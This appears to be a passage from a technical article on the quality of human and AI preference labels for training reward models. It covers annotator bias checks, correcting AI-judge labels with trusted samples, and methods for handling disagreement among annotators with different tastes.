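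A more serious limitation is that very clear pairs detect bias poorly. Suppose an annotator adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the longer answer. She chooses the shorter answer 98.4% of the time on a pair where 99% of unbiased people would, but only 45% of the time on a close pair where 57% would. Clear test questions therefore catch annotators who aren't reading, but one with a moderate preference for length passes nearly as often as an unbiased one. A reward model supplies the answers, so if it learned a bias from earlier annotators, an annotator who doesn't share that bias could be marked wrong.

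Checking close pairs is much more expensive. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume, as BBQ does, that an annotator either judges a pair carefully, here with probability η, or flips a coin. If an expert labels the same pair, the chance that they agree is

½ + 2η × (p − ½) × (q − ½)

where p and q are the probabilities that a careful annotator and the expert choose A. When both are 0.9, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 82% of the time. When both are 0.6, she agrees only 52% of the time, and someone flipping coins agrees 50% of the time. On three of four preference datasets, even an ideal test would need about 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator to tell careful work from careless work with reasonable confidence. A company that could afford so many expert checks might as well hire the experts as annotators.

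Their cheaper alternative is to show annotators some pairs twice. If a careful annotator gives the same verdict 95% of the time, one who guesses at random on a fifth of the pairs, and is equally careful on the rest, does so 86% of the time. This test doesn't require a correct answer, so it suits preference data, where annotators can legitimately disagree, as Liu, Wang and colleagues note. But it measures only how consistent annotators are, so it would miss one who always picks the longer answer.

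Both papers also model how annotators respond to pay. A bonus for reaching a pass mark gives annotators a reason to work just hard enough to pass. In theory, the company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under this bonus as the number of checks n grows. The loss shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, if pay rises steadily with the score instead.

### Correcting AI labels with a trusted sample

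Trusted labels can also correct a large set of cheaper ones. Suppose an AI judge has labelled 100,000 pairs of answers and picked the more formal answer in 62% of them. The developer gets trusted labels for a random sample of 1,000 of these pairs. In this sample, the more formal answer is preferred in 60% of the AI's labels and 52% of the trusted labels. The AI therefore overstates the preference for the more formal answer by 8 points, and the corrected figure for all pairs is 62 − 8 = 54%.

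Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The general formula is

corrected share = trusted share in sample + λ × (AI share in all pairs − AI share in sample)

where λ is usually between 0 and 1. The example uses a λ of 1, which gives 52 + (62 − 60) = 54. The trusted labels alone would give 52%, but the AI's labels suggest that the sample happened to contain slightly fewer pairs that favour A than the full set does.

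The correction also makes the estimate more precise if the AI agrees with the trusted labels often enough. The trusted labels alone give a standard error of 1.6 points. With the correction, the standard error is 1.0 if the AI agrees with them on 90% of pairs, but 1.7 if it agrees on only 70%. In the second case, a smaller λ would lower the standard error. The estimate is correct on average for any λ.

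This method corrects an average without identifying which labels are wrong, but an average is enough for training. Each training step changes the model using the average gradient over a batch, which gives the direction that most reduces the loss. The training program can compute one average gradient from the trusted labels and another from the AI's labels, then combine the two with the same formula.

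Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, deliberately apply only part of the correction. Each training step contains few trusted labels, so the estimate of the AI's bias is noisy, and subtracting all of it adds that noise to the gradient. A simplified version of their rule subtracts a fraction

a = B² / (B² + V/n)

of the estimated bias. Here B is the AI's true bias, V is the variance of the difference between its label and the trusted one, and n is the number of trusted labels in the step. This has the same form as the shrinkage weight for an annotator's offset. In the example with 90% agreement, a step with 16 trusted labels gives an a of 0.52, so the corrected figure averages 57.8% instead of 54%. Its typical error is 5.5 points, compared with 7.6 for the full correction and 8 for none.

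The comparison is less favourable over a whole training run, because noise largely averages out over thousands of steps while the remaining bias of 3.8 points has an effect in the same direction at every step. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a variant that gradually removes the bias.

Most of their experiments simulated AI labels by flipping correct ones at random, which tests the effect of noise, not bias. One experiment used labels from other reward models, which disagreed with people mainly on features such as length and formatting. The researchers trained the final layer of a three-billion-parameter reward model on about 4,000 trusted labels and a much larger number from another reward model. PP-SSL, an earlier method, uses the formula above and leaves no bias on average. The last four columns show accuracy on held-out pairs.

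| Source of the extra labels | Agreement with people | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (1B) | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained random scorer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling the labels without correction helped when the extra labels were fairly good and hurt when they were poor. ABC-Align did best in every row. In the last row, adding labels from a random scorer raised accuracy by five points, even though those labels contain no information about people's preferences. Part of ABC-Align's advantage may therefore come from steadier training, or from chance, since the results don't include margins of error. ABC-Align also did better with labels from Qwen than with more accurate ones from Llama.

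The method requires the trusted labels to come from a random sample of the pairs. If the developer mainly checked easy pairs, the AI's bias on the rest could be quite different from 8 points. The method also treats the trusted labels as the truth. If the people who supplied them favoured formal answers too, and overstated the preference for A by 5 points, the true figure would be 49%, and the corrected 54% would still give the wrong majority.

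### Letting an AI judge flag biased labels

A developer who can't afford many trusted labels might use software that recognises bias. Horter and colleagues use an AI judge to estimate whether a label reflects a cognitive bias. This estimate, D, determines a multiplier w on the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. They call w the rationality parameter and write it as β, but β already stands for the penalty strength in policy training. Setting w to 1 gives the ordinary formula, and a lower w means the annotator's choice depends less on the quality of the answers.

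Their larger dataset, CogBias, has about 29,000 multiple-choice items designed to trigger 29 biases. For each item, they kept the least biased option as the correct answer and the most biased one as the alternative. They then generated labels in which the biased answer was preferred one, three or five times as often as the correct one. The table shows how often the trained models chose the correct answer on 2,900 held-out items.

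| Biased labels for each correct one | Ordinary training | With the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before training, the model chose correctly 42.4% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The method prevented accuracy from collapsing in every case, but it did only slightly better than guessing when there were five biased labels for each correct one. On a smaller set of 205 questions, with three biased labels for each correct one, the method reached 49%, compared with about 10% for ordinary training.

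The gains behind these averages varied widely between types of bias. The judge identified the more biased answer at least 85% of the time for 21 of the 29 types, and on all of these, accuracy rose by more than 80 points over ordinary training. On the four types where the judge was close to guessing, accuracy rose by at most one point. The judge also scored certain biases backwards, so Horter and colleagues used 20 items of each type with known answers to find and reverse these scores. The method therefore also needed trusted labels, though far fewer than ABC-Align did.

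The researchers say that a low w gives suspect labels less weight in training. This is only partly true. A label's pull on the score gap is

w × σ(−w × lead)

where the lead is the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The table compares this with the simpler method of multiplying the whole loss by 0.3.

| Lead of the chosen answer | Ordinary label (w = 1) | Suspect label (w = 0.3) | Ordinary loss × 0.3 |
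|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.245 | 0.298 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.055 | 0.002 |

When the two answers have equal scores, the suspect label has less than a third of the pull of an ordinary one. The two labels have equal pull when the chosen answer leads by about 2.2, and the suspect label has about eight times as much when the lead is 5. This happens because a low w describes an annotator who often fails to notice which answer is better. If such an annotator still picks the same answer repeatedly, the formula implies that this answer must be much better.

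Lowering w for every label therefore makes the bias worse. If the biased answer wins three quarters of the votes, ordinary training puts it ahead by log 3, or about 1.1. With w at 0.3 for every label, that lead grows to 1.1/0.3, or about 3.7. Horter and colleagues tried fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and none did better than ordinary training. The method also failed on the smaller dataset when the judge rated only how likely a question was to trigger bias, without considering which answer the annotator had chosen.

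Their settings avoid most of the problem by keeping w close to 0 or 1. On CogBias, a label with a D of 0.3 gets a w of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 gets 0.05. If one label with a w of 0.95 favors the correct answer and three with a w of 0.05 favor the biased one, the correct answer ends up ahead by about 2.6, compared with 1.9 if the loss were multiplied by w. But if the judge is equally unsure about every label and gives them all a w of 0.3, the adjustment strengthens the bias it was supposed to remove, whereas multiplying the loss by 0.3 would leave the fitted lead unchanged.

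Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model override people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend the method by saying that it applies only where psychologists have shown that people reason badly. This defence is reasonable for the gambler's fallacy, which probability theory shows to be an error. A judge that flagged labels for favouring warmth or length would be harder to defend, because no comparable theory determines how warm or long an answer should be.

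### Intervening on the annotator's situation

A developer can change what an annotator experiences and see how her choices respond, rather than judging her labels after the fact. In Biechy and colleagues' simulations of confirmation bias, the user starts out believing an option succeeds 83% of the time, and the observer then makes it fail repeatedly. After 16 failures, an unbiased user's estimate has fallen to 23%, below the 33% and 38% she expects from the alternatives, so she will usually switch. A user who reads every failure as a success now believes the option succeeds 95% of the time and stays with it.

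When the observer made users stay with the option during the test, it could separate the two types almost completely after 16 rounds. When users could leave, it took 27 rounds, but unbiased users had fewer forced failures, 9.6 on average instead of 16.1. The tests could be this short because the simulated bias was extreme, with biased users misreading more than 99.9% of failures from the start. For some weaker biases, the observer still couldn't separate the types after 600 rounds.

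Such tests could be valuable because confirmation bias doesn't necessarily fade with experience. In another simulation, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users became stuck on an option that succeeded only half the time, although a better one was available. Collecting more of their choices would only have added evidence for the wrong option.

Biechy and colleagues suggest using genuine counter-evidence in low-stakes settings, with people's consent. They don't recommend forcing failures on real people. Sixteen failures in a row would frustrate anyone, and they think observers should never fabricate outcomes. In an annotation project, this might mean showing annotators a reliable source that contradicts an answer they chose confidently, then asking them to label similar pairs. A randomly chosen control group shown an unrelated source would help separate a change of belief from fatigue or annoyance.

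Even a clear result would need interpretation, because an annotator who still prefers the confident answer may be ignoring the evidence, or she may accept the correction but still prefer the answer for its clarity.

### Checking a correction

To tell whether a correction worked, a developer has to compare the result with something, and each available comparison assumes its own standard.

When researchers test a method by adding a bias to the labels themselves, they know exactly what it should remove. These tests can show that a method fails, and they are the only ones in which the size of the error is certain. But the researchers also decide which answer is correct and how the bias affects votes. Ferrara and colleagues generated biased votes with the same formula that BA-DPO assumes, and the correct answers in CogBias are the ones the dataset's own measure rates as least biased.

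Trusted labels avoid this problem if they are better than the labels being corrected, which isn't always clear. Frankel and colleagues trained a policy with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. ABC-Align predicted 72% of held-out labels when 5% of the training labels were trusted. Training on trusted labels alone reached 68% when 30% were trusted. Frankel and colleagues describe the trusted labels as human, but Liu, Cai and colleagues note that GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, so the experiment measured agreement with an AI judge.

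The seven ordinary pairs in the study of test questions have a related weakness. The researchers used only pairs on which a reward model strongly agreed with the recorded label. This made the answers clearer, but it also removed any pairs on which the two disagreed, where a shared bias would have been easiest to notice.

AI judges are the cheapest way to compare policies, but a judge may have the same bias the developer is trying to remove. Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 0.3 in log-odds, but the annotators and the judge both add 0.5 in favor of the long one. A policy trained with a perfect correction writes the short answer, while the uncorrected policy writes the long one. The judge picks the uncorrected policy's answer 55% of the time, so the correction looks like a failure. A judge that overrates brevity would approve a correction that had gone too far.

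The comparison is even weaker when the method's own reward model does the scoring. Horter and colleagues report that their adjusted policy beat the ordinary one on 71.8% of prompts when biased labels outnumbered correct ones three to one, but the scores came from the same adjusted reward model that trained the winning policy. They also report accuracy, which they rightly treat as the main result because it doesn't depend on either reward model.

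Using several standards helps if they are unlikely to share the same error. For the question about the South Pole, a historian can check how many men were in Scott's polar party, and an AI judge's taste in prose doesn't affect that number. If the correction is meant to remove a preference for length, the developer also has to decide how much detail readers should get, and should do so before seeing which policy wins.

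## When annotators want different things

Annotators can disagree about how much detail an answer should have without any of them being wrong. A method that infers one true label from their votes has to treat some of them as mistaken. Critics raised this objection before anyone trained chatbots on preference labels, and it applies even more strongly to preferences than to the tasks they discussed.

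### Disagreement as information

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked crowdworkers which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. The workers all agreed about a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They split over a sentence about how, when antibiotics were in short supply, DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus. This second sentence implies that antibiotics treat typhus but doesn't state it. The split showed that the sentence was a vague example, which a majority vote would have hidden. Aroyo and Welty concluded that "disagreement is not noise but signal", and they listed the belief in one correct interpretation first among seven myths about annotation.

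They still rejected a worker as low quality if she consistently disagreed with the crowd and didn't generally agree with any other worker. The second condition protects a minority whose members agree with one another.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. She divides existing methods into those that resolve variation, including majority voting and the Dawid–Skene model, and those that train on all the labels. She leaves open the hard problem of telling genuine variation from error. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 and argue that researchers searching for a ground truth still treat disagreement as technical noise.

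New methods for preference labels still do this. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the Crowd-BT formula to DPO, but with a separate reliability for each comparison instead of each annotator. When that reliability is below ½, the method treats the label as evidence for the answer the annotator rejected.

### Seven annotators against three

Suppose ten annotators label thousands of pairs of equally accurate answers, one concise and one detailed. Seven annotators prefer concise answers and three prefer detailed ones. All ten are equally careful, and each chooses the style they prefer 90% of the time and picks the other by mistake 10% of the time.

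The Dawid–Skene model, which estimates annotators' error rates together with the true label, takes the majority's taste as the truth:

| Annotators | Estimated accuracy | What a vote for the detailed answer counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Seven who prefer concise answers | 0.90 | 9-to-1 evidence for the detailed answer |
| Three who prefer detailed answers | 0.10 | 9-to-1 evidence for the concise answer |

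If all ten annotators vote according to taste, the seven votes for the concise answer multiply its odds by 9⁷, or about 4.8 million. The three votes against it multiply the odds by another 729, so the minority's opposition raises the probability the model assigns to the majority's answer.

The concise answer gets 66% of the individual votes. After a majority vote on each pair, it wins 88% of the pairs and ties on most of the others. With Dawid–Skene labels it wins more than 99%, so the training data contains almost no evidence of the minority's preference.

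The estimate of 0.10 correctly predicts how these three annotators vote, because they vote against the majority's taste 90% of the time, but it is a mistake to interpret it as a measure of accuracy. If the annotators were split five against five, the starting values would determine which group's taste counted as the truth.

The problem can also affect questions of fact. Suppose that in half the pairs one answer contains a factual error, and all ten annotators vote for the correct answer 90% of the time. The model uses a single confusion matrix for each annotator, so the minority's estimated accuracy averages about 0.5. Their votes then get almost no weight, even on the factual pairs, where they are as reliable as everyone else.

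A developer can tell from agreement rates whether minority annotators judge alike or click at random. In the original example, the three minority annotators agree with one another on 82% of pairs and with the majority on 18%, while someone clicking at random would agree with everyone about half the time. But the developer can't tell from these rates whether the three have a different taste or a shared bias, such as mistaking length for thoroughness.

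### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined how much real disagreement comes from taste, using MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the datasets on which Huang and colleagues tested RGPO. They restored the HelpSteer2 pairs that its makers had removed for high disagreement. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose different winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

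The researchers drew up a list of causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
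| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

One user asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and the annotators disagreed about which of two nonsense recipes was better. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server's virtues, and the other imitated its command prompt.

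Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes by reading the answers, without asking the annotators for their reasons. Most pairs of answers differ in length, so a careless vote can easily look like a difference in taste. It would help to know how often answers differed as much in length when the annotators agreed.

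Ferrara and colleagues treated length as a source of bias in MultiPref. Length may be both a source of bias and a point on which annotators differ, because they can share a general preference for long answers and still differ in how strong it is. BA-DPO tries to remove the shared preference, whereas the Dawid–Skene model keeps whatever the majority shares and treats the differences as errors.

Cao and colleagues estimated the reliability of annotators in MultiPref. Most scored close to 1, but a smaller group scored much lower whatever starting value the researchers chose. The researchers describe this group as noisy, but some of its members may have uncommon tastes instead. Checking whether they agree with one another could test this.

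Zhang and colleagues also found that ordinary reward models favour one answer almost as strongly when annotators are divided as when they agree. They trained a model on HelpSteer2 to predict the annotators' combined ratings. The gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 points when the annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they were strongly divided, and only 0.86 when most of them had called the pair a tie.

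If reward models detected divided opinion, they would give the two responses in a divided pair similar scores. When the researchers compared a strongly divided pair with one other pair, the divided pair had the smaller score gap 40–49% of the time, depending on the reward model, which is slightly worse than guessing. Training on every vote instead of the majority's choice didn't help. In theory, a model fitted to every vote should give a divided pair a small gap, but with only a few votes per pair it has to rely on features that predict votes on other pairs, such as length.

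AI judges have the same problem. A judge given the Arena-Hard instructions picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref pairs where annotators preferred different responses and 73% of pairs where they agreed. RGPO's gains on Arena-Hard are therefore weak evidence of how well it serves people with minority tastes.

### Lukewarm coffee

Pooling different tastes can also lead a model to produce something nobody wants. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two annotators who compared coffees at random temperatures. One liked iced coffee and the other hot coffee, and the dataset didn't record which annotator made each comparison. A model that assumed a single annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them liked.

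Lukewarm coffee does well because it is everyone's second choice. Suppose two annotators each cast half the votes, and each picks her favourite over lukewarm coffee 80% of the time and lukewarm coffee over the other's favourite 95% of the time. Lukewarm coffee then wins 57.5% of the votes against either of the other drinks. If the policy initially serves all three drinks equally often and β is 0.1, training raises lukewarm coffee's share to 91%. Serving mostly lukewarm coffee might be a fair compromise for a café that could make only one drink, but most cafés can ask customers what they want.

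Dumoulin and colleagues got a similar result with sentences. One simulated annotator preferred short sentences and the other long ones, and the model trained on their pooled votes wrote mainly medium-length sentences. When a single annotator liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. The researchers separated the two coffee drinkers' tastes without knowing who had cast each vote, but the same approach failed with the sentences.

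### The voting rule behind pooled training

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a vote but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion she was told to apply. They prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pooled votes ranks the answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of votes it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited votes, randomly chosen pairs and scores that can take any value.

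Suppose a prompt has three answers: a concise one, a detailed one, and a padded version of the detailed one. Six of ten annotators rank them concise, detailed, padded. The other four rank them detailed, padded, concise.

| Answer | Against concise | Against detailed | Against padded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

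The detailed answer gets the highest score, although six of the ten annotators like the concise one best. Without the padded answer in the dataset, the concise one would have won. The Borda count therefore depends on which other answers the developer included. Annotators can also gain by voting dishonestly. If the six claimed to prefer the padded answer to the detailed one, the detailed answer's average would fall to 40% and the concise one would win. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO follows the Borda count too.

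Pooled votes also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose this information is worth −1 to 80% of users and +10 to the rest. Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 1.2, but 80% of the votes go against it. With β at 0.1, training divides the odds of mentioning it by about a million.

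If the information were worth only +1 to low-income students, the average would be −0.6, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous if it meant catering to the people with the most extreme preferences.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long each annotator takes to choose. People tend to decide faster when they feel strongly, so response times could supply some of the information missing from the choices alone. But careless annotators also decide quickly, so a developer would need another way to identify them.

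### The case for a single label

Some disagreement between annotators is error. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labelling tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. If two people count how often a name appears in a document and get different totals, at least one is wrong. If they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, both may be judging honestly from their own experience. But people also misread and get tired on subjective tasks, so Kraus and Kroll reject the view that every label is equally valid.

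They also warn against forcing agreement. In one study they recount, researchers defined television violence so precisely that the labellers agreed with one another. But the definition put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have agreed with.

Preference labels are hard to place on this scale because a single pair can involve both kinds of judgment. In the South Pole example, annotators are judging a fact (the number of men in Scott's party) as well as a matter of taste (the right amount of background).

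Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared the two kinds of judgment on pairs whose labels people had checked with search engines and AI assistants. They split the pairs into objective and subjective ones and relabelled them in four ways. The table shows how often the new labels matched the checked ones.

| Source of the new labels | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
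| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

People matched the checked labels almost as often on subjective pairs as on objective ones, which suggests that many subjective pairs have a widely preferred answer. But the team gave priority to objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded pairs that an annotator couldn't decide on. Fewer than 20 people checked the labels, so a match on a subjective pair shows agreement with this small group, and the language models may have improved partly by learning the group's taste from the examples.

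Liu and colleagues also took pairs from the 14 million that their filters had rejected, swapped the winner and the loser, and added them to the training data. The reward model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels were therefore probably wrong by the benchmarks' standards. We can infer little from this about human annotators in the minority, because language models had supplied many of the labels in such public data. The researchers also note that benchmark pairs tend to have a clear winner, so the scores wouldn't reveal any harm on questions that divide people.

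Huang and colleagues defend RGPO by describing its hidden label as a "statistical estimator" that summarises conflicting votes. Wanting a summary is reasonable, but a good one would show how divided the annotators were. In the seven-to-three example, the inferred label is almost certain. If the estimated accuracies are used as reliability scores, RGPO also gives the pair a training weight of 0.81, close to the 0.88 for a unanimous vote. With equal reliability scores, the weight would be 0.56.

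The most practical defence of assuming a single true label is that a single deployed policy still has to choose an answer. Suppose 70% of users want concise answers, the rest want detailed ones, and the policy can't tell users apart. Always being concise satisfies 70% of them. Giving concise answers 70% of the time and detailed ones 30% of the time satisfies only 58%, although it looks fairer. Keeping the minority's votes in the data therefore doesn't help the minority unless the developer also changes how the policy chooses.

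The policy can ask what the user wants or cover several interpretations of an unclear request, rather than take the majority's side. Evaluation may discourage asking, since the AI judge in Zhang and colleagues' study scored clarifying questions an average of 6.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for answers that covered several interpretations.

### Matching annotators to a population

If the annotators differ from the people who will use the product, a developer can reweight their labels. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, adapt a standard method from opinion surveys. PAIR stands for Population-Aligned Instance Replication. Each annotator belongs to a group, and her labels get the weight

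w = group's share of the population / group's share of the annotators

Suppose half the population is type A and half is type B, but two thirds of the annotators are type A. The weights are 0.75 for type A and 1.5 for type B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the developer keeps one copy of each label from a type A annotator and two copies of each label from a type B annotator.

Eckman and colleagues tested this on 3,000 tweets, with simulated annotators who were more or less inclined to call a tweet offensive. When too many annotators were of the less inclined type, a classifier's predicted probabilities moved away from the population's views. PAIR corrected almost all of this. Accuracy on yes-or-no predictions hardly differed between the datasets, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem. PAIR didn't help with hate speech, which was much rarer, except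 on tweets where the original annotators had been closely divided.

In the example with seven annotators against three, if half the users want detailed answers, each annotator in the majority gets a weight of 0.71 and each in the minority gets 1.67. The concise answer's share of the vote then falls from 66% to 50%. The weighting makes this estimate somewhat less precise, because ten annotators with these weights provide about as much information as 8.4 with equal weights.

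Identifying the groups is harder. No census records how many people like detailed answers, so a developer would have to use characteristics such as age or education. These characteristics help only if they predict the labels, and Raj's results on PRISM suggest that they may not. This problem did not arise in the simulation because an annotator's type completely determined her tendency.

### Predicting a range of scores

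A reward model can also predict how much opinions of an answer will vary. In the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, each answer gets a mean score μ and a spread σ, and

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They tested the method on Anthropic's public comparisons, which mix judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in scores the answers themselves explained. This share was 89% for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined. The drop revealed that the labels followed different criteria, although the model didn't know which criterion applied to which label.

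On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. For a version that predicted a distribution of scores for each answer, the rate was 32% when answers were compared by their average scores, but 13% when they were compared by the bottom 1% of their predicted scores. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

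This cautious rule suits safety, where a strong objection from one point of view may be reason enough to avoid an answer. It would work badly for matters of taste, because a small group that hated lists could keep everyone from getting them.

Predicting a spread also requires more than wins and losses. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that two-way choices determine only the score gap divided by the noise. In the paper's model, the better answer gets 73% of the votes whether the score gap and noise scale are both 1 or both 3.

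Zhang and colleagues get around this by using ties and strengths of preference. In their model, an annotator's scores for two answers count as a tie if they differ by less than 0.5, and as a strong preference if they differ by at least 1.5. The table shows the predicted votes for two answers with the same average score, at two levels of spread in the difference between their scores.

| Standard deviation of the difference | Votes for A, without ties | Ties | Strong preferences |
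|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% | 62% |

Wins and losses alone can't distinguish people who hardly care from people who care a lot but disagree. The last two columns can.

On MultiPref, this model matched 66% of annotators' preferences, the same as an ordinary reward model. When given a strongly divided pair and another pair, it picked out the divided one 62% of the time. The earlier method scored 53% and 55% on these two tests. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the full distribution of ratings picked out the divided pair 65% of the time. These models are useful for finding prompts that people should review, but they make too many mistakes to settle individual cases. They also predict that people will disagree without identifying who wants which answer.

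Most datasets have too few votes per pair to learn such a distribution. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) use synthetic judgments to estimate how much users would disagree, then adjust the score gap in training accordingly. They report that this brings reward models closer to users' overall preferences on subjective examples. The method is inexpensive, but it depends on synthetic judges disagreeing the way people do.

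### Modelling individuals and juries

*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) avoids pooling by fitting a separate Bradley–Terry reward model to each user's comparisons. In the example with seven annotators against three, the models for the three would correctly predict a preference for detail, and only those annotators' slips would count as errors.

The main obstacle to modeling annotators individually is a lack of data, since annotators like those in MultiPref each supply far too few votes to train a separate language model. Developers can share most of the model across annotators and train only a small part separately for each one, or shrink individual estimates toward the group average. Even then, a model of one annotator helps a new user only if the two have similar tastes.

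A jury model turns these individual predictions into a decision. The developer chooses who is on the jury, predicts how each member would vote, and takes the majority or median verdict. For medical advice, the jury might include patients as well as doctors. Someone still has to choose the population, but the choice is explicit. If five jurors are drawn at random from a large group in which 70% prefer concise answers, 84% of juries will favor concise answers and the other 16% will reach the opposite verdict, even though they come from the same group.

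### Mixtures of types

A mixture model is a compromise between one model for everyone and one for each person. It assumes a few types of annotator, estimates which type each annotator probably belongs to, and learns what each type prefers. EM-DPO, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits to Chidambaram and colleagues, alternates between the last two steps, much as the Dawid–Skene model does. In the seven-against-three example, two types would be enough to preserve both tastes while still treating occasional slips as errors.

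But two-way comparisons may not reveal the types. Suppose each vote comes from a different anonymous person, and consider two possible populations:

| Population | Half rank the answers | The other half rank them |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | C, B, A |
| Second | B, A, C | C, A, B |

In both populations, every pair of answers splits the votes 50–50, so even unlimited pairwise votes can't distinguish the two populations. But everyone in the first population ranks B second, while everyone in the other ranks A second. If each person picked the best of all three answers, nobody in the first population would choose B and nobody in the other would choose A.

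According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this kind of problem leads Chidambaram and colleagues to argue for comparisons among three answers or other richer feedback. Recording who made each comparison also helps if each person labels enough related pairs. An annotator who chooses A over B and B over C must belong to the first population, if she made no mistakes.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that when a form has no tie option, a split vote may come from groups with lasting differences in taste, from people who had to choose although neither answer seemed better, or from both. A mixture model could wrongly classify indifferent people as a separate type.

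Even after finding the right types, a developer who trains a separate policy for each one needs a way to match users to policies. The developer can ask new users whether they prefer short or detailed answers, or infer this preference from earlier conversations. If the developer always matched users correctly, the product would satisfy both the 30% who want detail and the 70% who don't.

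## When an annotator has no settled preference

In the example with seven annotators against three, every annotator had a fixed taste and only occasionally picked the wrong answer. A second criticism of the single true label is that an annotator may have no fixed taste about the answers in front of her. Her recorded label would then have no true label behind it, even if only her preferences mattered. Mood and fatigue can push an annotator away from her usual view, but she may not have a usual view even when she is rested.

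### Answers without opinions

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, a 1964 paper by the political scientist Philip Converse, reported on interviews in which Americans answered the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had flipped a coin. Answers from the first and second interviews predicted those in the third equally well. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the second interview's answers should have been the better predictor.

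Converse concluded that some people had fixed views and the rest answered at random. If a share s has fixed views, then

share on the same side twice = s + (1 − s)/2

so 13 in 20 implies that only 30% had a fixed view. Even among those who gave the same answer twice, fewer than half did. This model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity. It fitted other questions slightly less well, apparently because a few people had really changed their minds. Survey researchers call a response with no opinion behind it a non-attitude.

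Other researchers argued that people had stable attitudes which vague questions measured badly, a argument Smith (1981) reviews in *Nonattitudes*. Converse had replied that people who raised an issue unprompted gave much steadier answers to the same questions, so the wording was clear enough for those who cared. Smith thinks the division into two groups is too rigid and that attitudes lie on a continuum. He also reports that offering a "don't know" option typically raises the share of people who choose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. When a preference form has no tie or "unsure" option, the data don't show which annotators would have chosen one.

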